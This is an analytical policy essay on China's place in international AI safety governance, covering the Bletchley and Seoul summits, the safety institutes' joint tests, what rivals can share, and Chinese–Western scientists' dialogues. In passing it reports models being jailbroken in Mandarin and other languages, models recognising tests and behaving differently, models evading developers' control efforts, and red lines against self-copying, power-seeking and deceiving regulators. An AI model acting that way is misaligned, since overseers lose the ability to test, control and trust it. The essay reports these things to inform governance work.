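Sunak argued that a scheme for controlling AI cannot work if one of the leading developers stays outside it. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, agreed. He wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that no rules could properly be called global without Beijing's signature. The best counterargument in 2023 was that China was not yet at the frontier. Jeffrey Ding told Henshall that ChatGPT sometimes outperformed the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu even in Chinese. An agreement among the governments whose companies built the strongest models could have dealt with most of the immediate danger. But Ding also thought that heavy Chinese investment might soon close the gap. Allies who write rules without a fast follower will have to reopen them when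 it catches up.

Garfinkel and Heim reported on a workshop where several experts thought the summit might be the only chance to include China in productive talks, because it was shut out of the G7 and the OECD. China already has a seat at the United Nations, but the experts doubted that so large a body would make progress. Allies' right to form their own groups is also a poor reason to limit a new summit to allies.

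The same experts believed that Chinese policy was still open to influence, but that this "plasticity" would fade as Beijing wrote its own rules. They expected China to accept a framework more readily if it had helped to create it. Air Street Press thought it was already too late to influence Chinese policy. China had been regulating algorithms for years, mainly to control information, and its rules for generative AI required content to reflect "Socialist Core Values". Huw Roberts, an Oxford doctoral student, saw this early start as a reason to invite China, because Britain could learn from its experience. Air Street Press was surely right that a summit would not change Chinese censorship. But rules about content do not determine how a government will deal with biological weapons or loss of control of AI, and Beijing had decided much less about those subjects.

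Martin also pointed out that excluding China would do nothing to slow its development of AI. That is true, but an invitation would not slow it either, so the point answers an objection without giving a reason to invite China. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, suggested a route to cooperation in which pressure comes before talks. If export controls convinced Chinese leaders that China could not keep up, they might push for strict international rules to hold the Americans back. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, doubted that export controls would be enough in the long run.

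### Arguments against

The most common objection was that Beijing would not keep its word. Air Street Press cited market-opening commitments that China made on joining the World Trade Organization in 2001 and, it said, was still violating. It also cited the months-long cover-up of the SARS outbreak in 2002 and the suppression of doctors' early warnings about Covid-19. Trager answered that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 although nobody thought their relations were good. Both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading, and a state is likely to keep a promise that serves its own interests. This argument answers the concern about trade commitments better than the concern about cover-ups, because China's leaders also had an interest in stopping epidemics and officials still hid the early cases. An agreement on AI incidents would depend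 on officials disclosing them.

Drexel reported a related complaint from American diplomats. They had tried to separate common problems such as climate change, space debris and biological risks from the wider rivalry, but found that China kept subordinating those problems to its manoeuvres against the United States. Good intentions on AI safety would not prevent this kind of linkage. A host outside the US-China rivalry may have slightly more success, which was part of the case for Britain issuing the invitation.

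Critics also feared that attendance would confer legitimacy on a government that uses AI to repress the Uighurs in Xinjiang. Chinese media did publish a photograph of Wu chatting with other delegates. But a vice-minister's attendance adds little to the standing of a permanent member of the UN Security Council, and the British hosts kept him out of their own photograph. Britain also wanted some legitimacy for itself, and Chatham House thought China's presence would help it assert a role in governing AI, at a summit that several G7 leaders were expected to miss.

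Two possible objections to the invitation were that China's presence would weaken the declaration and stop allies from speaking frankly. One expert at the workshop opposed inviting China because it could make the summit less productive. Garfinkel and Heim accepted that some subjects might be discussed less openly with Chinese officials in the room, but replied that smaller groups could meet separately, which is what Britain arranged. The UK government's statement on testing, which the leaders agreed without China, is hedged just as much as the declaration. In it, governments plan to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances", to take account of international standards "where possible", and to share results when they can do so safely. China's absence probably matters more for references to democracy, such as the one the leaders adopted in Seoul, than for how firmly governments commit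 themselves.

Finally, China might subvert an institution from within. According to Air Street Press, China had tried to move decisions about the internet to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that sets technical standards, from bodies in which companies and engineers also take part. It had used the firm Huawei to promote a protocol there that would let network operators read and block traffic. Air Street Press added that Chinese company delegates had to take their phones into the voting booth to prove that they had voted correctly. These are good reasons for caution about a permanent organisation with votes and staff, but the Bletchley summit had neither, so there was little for China to subvert. Air Street Press also acknowledged that democracies had blocked most of these efforts, which they could do because they were taking part too. And a state kept out of other countries'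 institutions may set up its own, as China proposed to do in 2025.

Air Street Press wanted the democracies to agree among themselves first, because they had not settled whether they were trying to prevent catastrophes, set standards or widen access to AI. Britain held both a broad meeting and one for allies over the same two days.

### Whether Bletchley influenced China

As the summit closed, Sunak told reporters that some people had said Britain should not invite China and others had said China would never agree to anything. "Both were wrong," he said. He was right that China would agree to something, since it signed the Bletchley Declaration, but it is harder to establish whether the signature led to anything.

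The Seoul summit, six months later, was disappointing. China attended, and the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) also lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. But China did not sign the ministers' statement, which planned thresholds for severe risk. This was the most specific of the summit texts open to China, and the only one it refused. The leaders' statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, expressly followed on from the leaders' session at Bletchley, which China had missed. Garfinkel and Heim's experts had warned that Beijing would be more inclined to reject principles drafted without it. Its refusal in Seoul is consistent with that warning, but also with anger over chips or a dislike of thresholds.

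British and Chinese officials kept talking about AI. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) urged the foreign secretary, David Lammy, to raise AI safety on his visit to China in October 2024. Singer took three proposals from a statement by Western and Chinese scientists: governments could prepare together for emergencies, agree to stop work on models that reached certain levels of risk, and fund independent research on safety and verification. He thought these carried little danger of strengthening China's capabilities, but wanted British experts to vet any technical exchange first.

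The talks that followed were tamer. The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department and a British Foreign Office director chaired them in Beijing on 20 May 2025. The Chinese ministry's readout, *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), records an exchange of views on policy, an agreement to stay in touch on global governance, and support for developing countries and for the UN's Global Digital Compact. It mentions neither loss of control nor model testing. The British may have raised both, since governments choose what to include in a readout, but nothing in this one shows that either side learned anything new.

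MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) describes another round on 20 May 2026. The date, the two chairs and the agencies are the same as the year before, so the entry may be a misdated copy of the earlier announcement. But MLex says the meeting was on a Wednesday, which matches 20 May in 2026, not 2025.

In talks between senior politicians, AI had become one of several topics. When Keir Starmer visited Beijing in January 2026, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, listed it with energy, manufacturing and shipping as an industry for cooperation, according to a Xinhua account relayed by CBBC (2026), the British business council for trade with China. In June, Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper grouped it with trade, finance, energy and climate, according to the Chinese account in MLex (2026). The contacts have continued through a change of governing party in Britain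 and a spying prosecution, but they have not yet produced a published British–Chinese commitment on frontier AI comparable to Singer's proposals.

Chinese policy on AI safety has advanced more than British–Chinese diplomacy on it. In July 2024 a plenary meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight of AI safety, and a study guide that Xi helped to edit linked it to national security. Premier Li and Foreign Minister Wang Yi have called for measures to prevent loss of control over AI. Singer notes that Chinese leaders repeatedly praise Bletchley, but he attributes the growing agreement between China and the West to developments inside each country.

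The timing supports him. Prominent Chinese academics had signed a public statement on the risks of AI before Britain sent its invitation. The week before the summit, Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, joined Western colleagues in calling for tighter regulation, and Drexel suspected that officials had approved the call in advance. Xi's governance initiative also preceded the summit. Bletchley may have helped Chinese officials who were already worried by giving them a respectable international document to cite, but this is a guess. Praising the summit commits Beijing to nothing and lets it present itself as a founder of AI governance.

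By September 2026 a Chinese standards committee had published a framework that lists the risks of models deceiving their evaluators, escaping from test environments and improving themselves. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that the framework is guidance rather than law. The risks it lists are recognisably the "issues of control" in the Bletchley Declaration, but three years of technical progress had made them much harder for any government to overlook, with or without a summit. The best-documented effect of inviting China is its agreement to support Bengio's scientific report, for which countries were to nominate expert advisers.

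### What partial admission protected and what it cost

Members of the leaders' session planned to develop common testing methods, exchange skills, lend one another staff and share test results, including those on dangers to national security. Such results are sensitive, so there was good reason to keep China out of the follow-up work. The arrangement also held the coalition together. The United States, the European Union and Japan had all objected to China's invitation, but all three came and joined the testing plan.

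The drawback was that China did not join the summit's most concrete commitment. The principle that governments should see new models tested before release was not secret, and Britain published it the same day. China could have endorsed it and tested its own models at home while the allies kept their methods and results to themselves, just as the Americans had kept the engineering of nuclear locks secret. It is unclear whether Britain ever asked China to do this. China's science ministry would not tell Reuters why China had not agreed to the plan.

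Britain divided the second day by guest list, though it could have divided it by subject. The division lasted because the leaders in Seoul, and later the network of AI safety institutes, built on the session held without China. Britain also slighted China unnecessarily by refusing to say who had attended which sessions. Keeping Wu out of the photograph may have spared Sunak some criticism in Parliament, but it protected no sensitive information and left a Chinese ministry to announce that its own delegate had been at the meeting.

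## The network of AI safety institutes without China

Britain and the United States each set up an *AI safety institute* in late 2023, a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Several other governments followed. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a network to link them. China has never belonged to the network, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

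Test results can also reveal a model's capabilities, which is an argument for keeping a rival out. The strength of that argument depends on what the members share with each other.

### How China came to be outside

The network's founding text is the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, which leaders adopted at the session China did not attend. Italy and Germany signed it and were potential members, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), but in September 2024 the American government named Kenya as the final member instead. Kenya had not signed, so the founders were willing to admit a non-signatory.

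Governments did not need an existing institute to join the network. In *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, Elmgren and Guest listed seven governments that had one by the network's first meeting in November 2024, and three members, Australia, Kenya and South Korea, were not among them. China had not designated a national institute by then, but this can't be what kept it out.

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (December 2025) and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) both list the network's ten members. Neither sets out a rule for admission or mentions China, so they do not explain why the members left it out.

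### Three joint tests

The institutes ran their first joint test in October and November 2024, before they met in San Francisco. Teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that on a set of school mathematics problems the Americans scored the model at 96.4 per cent and the Singaporeans at 89.9. The teams then exchanged code and output logs, and found that they had used different methods to pick the model's answer out of its text and different limits on how much it could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2. On a reading test, where the Americans had put more work into their instructions to the model, the scores ran from 73.3 to 82.7.

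The problems were easy and the institutes cared mainly about procedure, but the result matters for any agreement between rivals. If two governments had promised to hold back every model that scored above 90 per cent on a test of some dangerous capability, the methods of that first round would have led Singapore to release a model that the United States held back.

The second test, in February 2025, covered ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, including in Mandarin. They were weakest against *jailbreaking*, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. In Mandarin and some other languages, the models sometimes gave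 a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. Singapore tested every language, and Australia independently reran the Mandarin prompts. The network can evidently test in Chinese without China's participation. But Vij and colleagues also found that literal translation was inadequate and that most languages had few reviewers, and Chinese testers could have helped with both problems.

The third test, whose findings were published in July 2025, covered *agents*, AI systems that plan and use software tools to carry out tasks. One strand looked at fraud and leaks of private information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the testers rewrote many existing questions as orders, so that "how can I do this" became "do this for me", and gave the agents simulated tools that could do no real damage. The safer of the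 two agents behaved acceptably in about 57 per cent of tasks in its best language, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The best result in the earlier, conversational test was about 99 per cent, though the models and questions differed. AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in roughly a quarter of cases. In the other strand, on hacking, the agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate the agents' abilities.

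Little in these tests needed to be kept from China, since the institutes relied mainly on public question sets, mostly used downloadable models and published what they learned. The United States took part in the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the other two, although Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) recorded its attendance at the directors' meeting that July.

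In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government presented the work as a way to build public trust, which it called vital to the adoption of AI. In 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, on topics such as choosing suitable tests and keeping proper logs. The shift to measurement weakens the case for secrecy, since good measurement practice is hardly sensitive information, but it also means that membership has less to do with preventing catastrophes.

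### Whom to call in China

China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, dates from February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. It is a coalition of existing organisations rather than a new government agency. Its participants include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute attached to the industry ministry. In July 2025 the association convened the session at which Chinese companies updated their safety commitments, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

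A foreign institute could therefore find a Chinese contact, but the right one depends on the question. Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT do testing themselves. The Cyberspace Administration of China registers public-facing models and oversees their security assessments, and a national standards committee, TC260, drafts the technical rules. In an emergency, the natural contact might be CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, which helped write China's framework on AI risk. The association can make introductions among these bodies, but as a coalition of research organisations it cannot commit the Chinese government. A foreign tester who needed an official answer within an afternoon would probably have to try several offices.

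### Four risks and four kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues offer the fullest analysis of which safety work rivals can share. They distinguish four risks:

- The work may make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways.
- It may help the rival's AI more than one's own.
- It may expose other national secrets, such as weak points in a power grid that researchers had to study in order to judge the danger of an AI attack.
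- It may give a hostile partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a *backdoor*, a secret way in, in shared software.

They then rate four areas of work against each risk.

| | More capable AI everywhere | Rival gains more | Exposes other secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
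| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

*Verification* here means research into how to check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. It rates well on the first two risks because confirming a claim does not improve the model, and the partners can limit the checks to properties they already know. Exposing secrets is a greater risk, since a partner who helps design checks for chips may need to know how the chips work, and an inspector counting processors will also see the security system. A rival could also build a flaw into the checking method and use it later to fake compliance. The suggested remedy is to develop the method openly and pay outsiders to find flaws.

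*Protocols*, meaning written procedures and good practices, score best because the partners are writing down what both already know, and they can leave out any topic that touches on national security. The remaining political danger is that states and companies sometimes bend international standards to their own advantage.

*Infrastructure* covers shared computers and software for safety research. A computing cluster that can run safety experiments can also train a harmful model, and a partner may tamper with it. Connecting it to existing national systems could reveal how those systems work. Sharing does offer some protection, because each side is more likely to notice what the other does with the equipment. Simple testing software is much safer to share, and Britain and Singapore have already made theirs public.

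*Evaluations*, the institutes' own work, mostly measure a model without improving it. But testers need techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, and these can be valuable in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues cite telling a model to "think step by step", which noticeably improved its answers on many tasks. Developers have since built the instruction into some products. Tests of weapons knowledge or hacking also draw on specialist expertise that may be secret.

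The ratings in the table are the authors' judgments, and none is above moderate. Two of the authors work at the Safe AI Forum, which organises talks between Chinese and Western scientists, so a sceptic might have rated more harshly. The order of the four areas still seems right, and the reasons are more useful than the labels. "Evaluations" includes both checking a model for biased answers and testing whether it helps with nerve agents. The authors acknowledge this variation, but a single rating can't reflect it.

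They also do not try to measure the benefits. Protocols are safe to share partly because they reveal little, so a government would learn little about its rival's systems by agreeing on one. A protocol would be valuable only if it changed what the two governments do.

### Sharing a procedure for reporting incidents

Much of the material for such a procedure is already public. Zhang and colleagues describe Chinese guidelines from September 2025 that sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The European Union's code of practice gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Two governments that wanted a common procedure might go about it like this:

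1. They compare their existing categories and pick out the incidents that could hurt the other country, such as an AI system that is attacking foreign networks.
2. They agree how severe an incident must be and how soon the report is due.
3. They decide what the report contains. It could give the time, the visible effects, whether the incident is still going on and what the recipient should do to protect itself. It would leave out the model's design and the details of how it got loose.
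4. Each names an office that is always staffed.
5. They rehearse with an invented incident, which shows whether the office answers and whether both sides read the categories in the same way.

Nobody can build a better model from a reporting form, so the first two risks hardly arise. Only a completed form might contain secrets. For example, a rival may learn from a report that a model is capable of breaking out of its test environment. That is a reason to keep reports short, and it may also tempt governments not to send them. As for the last risk, a dishonest partner could send a false alarm or argue for a definition of "incident" that excludes its own practices. Either would make the procedure less useful without making the partner's AI stronger.

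### Sharing a test for biological weapons capability

In the second case, the package contains questions about making or spreading a dangerous pathogen, reference answers written by specialists, instructions for getting the best performance out of the AI model, and a score above which the model's developer must add safeguards or withhold it. A government that hands over the whole package gives away several things.

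The questions and answers can teach the reader. A large state with its own biologists may learn little, but each additional copy could be stolen. The choice of questions also suggests which steps the authors consider hardest. The instructions may help the recipient get more from its own models. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, the scoring lets anyone trying to build a model that is good at this work measure their progress.

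Sharing test questions can also ruin the test. A developer may train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score is then weak evidence of how the model would handle new ones. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian institute on the site of ISED, the federal industry department, therefore advises evaluators to withhold a large part of their test sets, including harmless ones.

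For dangerous subjects, the post recommends explaining how the evaluators made and checked the questions, and perhaps adding invented examples, while keeping the real questions secret. It recommends giving more detail to trusted governments and the model's developer than to the public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which reflects discussions in that industry body for AI companies, has a similar scheme. It allows wider circulation only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm.

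With a rival, this approach would mean sharing the method and the definition of unacceptable help while letting each side write its own questions, much as Soviet engineers built their own nuclear locks. But neither side could tell whether the other's test was any good. A government under pressure from its companies could write an easy test and truthfully report that every model had passed.

A technical remedy may eventually exist. One side would put its test questions and the other would put its model inside a sealed computing environment that releases only the score. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations that such environments can protect test questions. But both sides would have to trust the hardware and software, which brings back the danger of backdoors, and they would still have to decide who sees the score. The score is sensitive too, because a spy could use it to identify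 which model is worth stealing.

An easier option is to test for knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge. WMDP, an American-made public set of multiple-choice questions, does this and leaves out the most hazardous material. Chinese researchers use it and don't need anyone's permission to do so.

### How far Chinese testing has converged

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, including hacking, biological threats and loss of control. Its *yellow lines* are early warnings that call for extra protection, and its *red lines* mark unacceptable risk and can lead to limits on further development or release. For testing biological risk, it recommends two American test sets, WMDP and LAB-Bench. Developers following it would estimate a model's abilities before training, test it before release and monitor it afterwards,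 as the leading Western companies' safety policies also require in some form.

The laboratory also applied the framework to Chinese and Western models and published the results that month. It found that no model had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Although those models are now old, the results show that a Chinese laboratory was studying much the same questions as the Western institutes and was willing to publish awkward findings.

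Government bodies have moved in the same direction. The framework from TC260 and CNCERT lists weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control among its risks. In November 2025 CAICT reported tests of fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and judged two high-risk. It was concerned partly about how often non-professionals could obtain complete attack code, and its report cited British and European frameworks. Zhang and colleagues see similar ideas in the European code and in new laws in California and New York, all of which call for developers to explain in advance how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them.

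The evidence on Chinese companies is less encouraging. Seventeen of them signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five more joined the updated version in July 2025. The signatories promised to assess models before release and keep testing them. The July version adds a reference to the abuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", which Zhang and colleagues say may refer to catastrophic misuse. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to hack and to copy themselves, but it did not publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests were serious or what the company would have done if a model had failed.

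Chinese regulation does not yet close this gap. The national standard for generative AI covers 31 risks, all concerning content, discrimination, fair dealing, individual rights or reliability. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers maintain policies tied to the results, which suggests that this is not yet normal practice. Chinese and Western researchers now share many methods, but it is unclear how many Chinese developers use them on their own best models.

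### An observer's seat or a trusted circle

Before the San Francisco meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) considered both a tiered structure for the network and whether to include China. One way to combine the two ideas would be to make China an observer, which would attend sessions on method and join tests of downloadable models but receive nothing sensitive.

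The first joint test is a good argument for this. The American and Singaporean scores agreed only after the teams had gone through each other's code and logs, which they could not have done from a finished report. If governments ever want to compare Chinese and Western results, their testers will need practice at it. Two laboratories could run such an exercise without a seat for anyone, since the model and the questions are public, and American researchers already write more papers with Chinese colleagues than with those of any other country. But a few joint papers do not give the institutes' own staff any practice, and somebody still has to organise the exercise.

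Defenders of a trusted circle can point to the sensitive material its members may one day share. The Canadian post names the members as suitable recipients for records of successful jailbreaks, which others could use to repeat the jailbreaks if the records leaked. Members might hesitate to send such records to a network with a Chinese observer, even one who never attended the closed sessions. A single suspected leak could end the arrangement, as espionage accusations ended the exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories.

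But the group whose information needs protecting may be smaller than the network. The British and American institutes, whose countries' companies and laws differ from those of the other members, tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024. Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that these two institutes should withhold some kinds of information from the rest of the network and judge others case by case. If they follow that advice, the most sensitive material will not reach most of the existing members, let alone an observer.

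The stronger objection to a seat for China is political. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and the United States already seems to play only a small part in the joint tests. If it left because China was given a seat, the network would lose more than it gained. China might also refuse the kind of second-class place it had at Bletchley. A single joint test of a downloadable model with China would avoid both problems, because it would not require agreement on anyone's status. The members could ask the China AI Safety and Development Association to choose the Chinese team, which would also give them a contact in China.

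## Unofficial talks between Chinese and Western scientists

China is not a member of the network of AI safety institutes, but its scientists regularly meet Western colleagues to discuss the dangers of AI. The best-known of these meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have produced five joint statements since 2023. Supporters hope these unofficial talks will lay the groundwork for official ones. Finding out whether they have requires tracing particular ideas and people from the meetings into government.

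### How the dialogues work

Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. They were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Later meetings took place in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in April 2026.

The Safe AI Forum runs the series with different partners each time. Its partner in Venice was the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and one of its two partners in Shanghai was the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, states that the forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, but the page does not name the forum's donors.

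The participants write their statements within days, which leaves little time for anyone to clear the wording with a government. In Venice they spent the first day discussing subjects such as early-warning thresholds and verification, and turned those discussions into a statement. The next day they presented it to a group of policymakers and other experts, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. In London they drafted and signed a text within three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

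Four of the 19 people who signed the Ditchley statement worked at Chinese institutions, as did about half of those who signed the Beijing statement, including the head of the AI company Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research. Signatories did not necessarily travel to the meetings. Geoffrey Hinton signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) suggests that he first visited China in July 2025.

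### What the scientists asked for

The first statement appeared on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. CHAI, Russell's research centre, published the text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories wanted governments to register models above a certain capability level, monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted "clear red lines" and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, but did not say what the lines should be.

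The Beijing meeting supplied five. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself, or create a similar or more able system, without explicit human approval and assistance;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
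- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. An international audit would check each country's regulations, and access to global markets would depend on the result.

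IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting that September, makes three main proposals. National safety authorities would agree on emergency plans, incident reporting and *tripwires*, which are signs of danger that trigger a response. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit a *safety case*, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince other scientists that the system is safe. Governments and philanthropists would pay for independent research into safety and into ways for states to check one another's claims. The signatories asked states to cooperate on AI safety separately from their competition over AI capabilities. They asked for "a significant fraction" of research spending and no longer named a third as the target.

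The signatories of the Shanghai statement in July 2025 were mainly concerned with deception. They wrote that some AI systems had already shown an ability and a tendency to evade their developers' efforts to keep them safe and under control. Concordia AI noted that earlier statements had treated such risks as mostly in the future. The signatories called for safety testing and monitoring before and after release, red lines that outsiders could verify with the help of an international body, and research into systems that are safe by design.

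The London statement of April 2026, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives in English and Chinese, is about terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. The signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year. They asked for:

- thresholds of hacking ability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone";
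- early access for trusted defenders, so that they can repair weaknesses first, and identity checks on users of the most dangerous models;
- arrangements among leading AI powers, especially the United States and China, for sharing signs of AI-enabled attacks;
- mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and the removal of the most dangerous biology from the training data of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download.

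The 2024 red line on cyberattacks seems to have failed. The Beijing signatories said no system should be able to carry out a seriously damaging attack on its own. Two years later, the London signatories wrote that some systems could already carry out offensive operations that once took specialists weeks, and they focused on limiting the damage.

Non-state actors are a sensible subject for rivals to discuss, since neither government has to admit to anything or give up its own hackers. But the statement's English version defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, while the Chinese version defines them as those acting without a government's authorisation. A private firm that hacks for an intelligence service would fit the English definition but not the Chinese one. In the final appeal, the stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in English,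 but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. These differences are probably translation errors and do little harm in a scientists' appeal, but in an agreement between governments, the difference in definitions could determine which attacks each side had to report.

### Singapore as host

Singapore belongs to the network of AI safety institutes and is on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. In April 2025 it invited researchers to agree on which safety research mattered most. The result was the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). According to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, it reflects the shared priorities of more than 100 experts from 11 countries. A second meeting in May 2026 drew participants from 13 countries and produced a new edition.

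Five of the 14 members of the 2026 steering committee came from Chinese organisations. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. Nobody from OpenAI, Google or Alibaba had signed the first three IDAIS statements. People from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and the EU's AI Office worked on the text with two people from CAICT in China. Singapore brought several of the network's members together with Chinese experts without anyone having to decide China's status in the network.

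The contributors to *Singapore Consensus 2026* took part in their individual capacities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The writers began with research proposals drawn largely from the scientific report that governments had supported at Bletchley, sent a draft to all participants, and revised it over several rounds of comments. They covered only technical research, not policy research, which probably made agreement easier.

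The 2025 edition divided the research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues added a fourth, *societal resilience*, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. It includes patching weak software faster and responding to incidents. They also gave more weight to two problems that affect any agreement between rivals:

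- Open-weight models were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and users could remove their safeguards. A delay by one country's leading companies would therefore buy limited time if another country's companies published similar models.
- Some models had begun to recognise when they were being tested and to behave differently. Apollo Research, which tests models for such behaviour, concluded that its evaluation of one of Anthropic's Claude models could not provide reliable evidence about the model's real aims.

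A new companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access its task requires and making sure people can interrupt it.

The writers compare AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete but cooperate on aviation safety. They think competitors can often safely share risk thresholds, risk management standards, certain verification methods and some evaluations, as long as they protect sensitive intellectual property. They cite Bucknall and colleagues, who were more cautious about sharing evaluations.

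### The Brookings–Tsinghua meetings

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held regular meetings on AI and national security. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, were the first to lead the two sides. The organisers call the series unofficial, but many former officials and military officers who still know people in government have taken part, so it functions much like a semi-official dialogue.

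The participants have discussed which targets should be off limits to weapons that use AI and how people should supervise such weapons. In 2024 the two institutions published a glossary of AI terms to show where American and Chinese experts understood them differently. The two versions of the London statement show why such work is useful before anyone negotiates a text.

Human control of nuclear weapons is the proposal that people are most likely to trace from these meetings to official talks. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was close to what the Brookings–Tsinghua participants had been discussing for five years, but the American government had already adopted the principle in its 2022 nuclear policy review. The meetings may have helped Chinese officials understand the idea or trust the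 motive behind it, though that would be hard to document.

Fu also signed IDAIS statements, and her former centre at Tsinghua still promotes joint technical work. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that Chinese and American scientists should work out together what evidence a developer must provide and how outsiders can check it without seeing the model's weights or trade secrets.

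### Which ideas reached governments

During the Cold War, a proposal from unofficial talks between scientists did reach national leaders. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at one of the Pugwash conferences, a series of unofficial meetings on nuclear weapons, suggested that sealed automatic earthquake detectors could help monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Before the end of the year, Khrushchev had offered Kennedy a few such stations on Soviet soil, and the idea was unusual enough to make its source clear. Even so, the two governments never agreed on how many inspections should accompany the stations, and in 1963 they banned only the tests they could detect without either.

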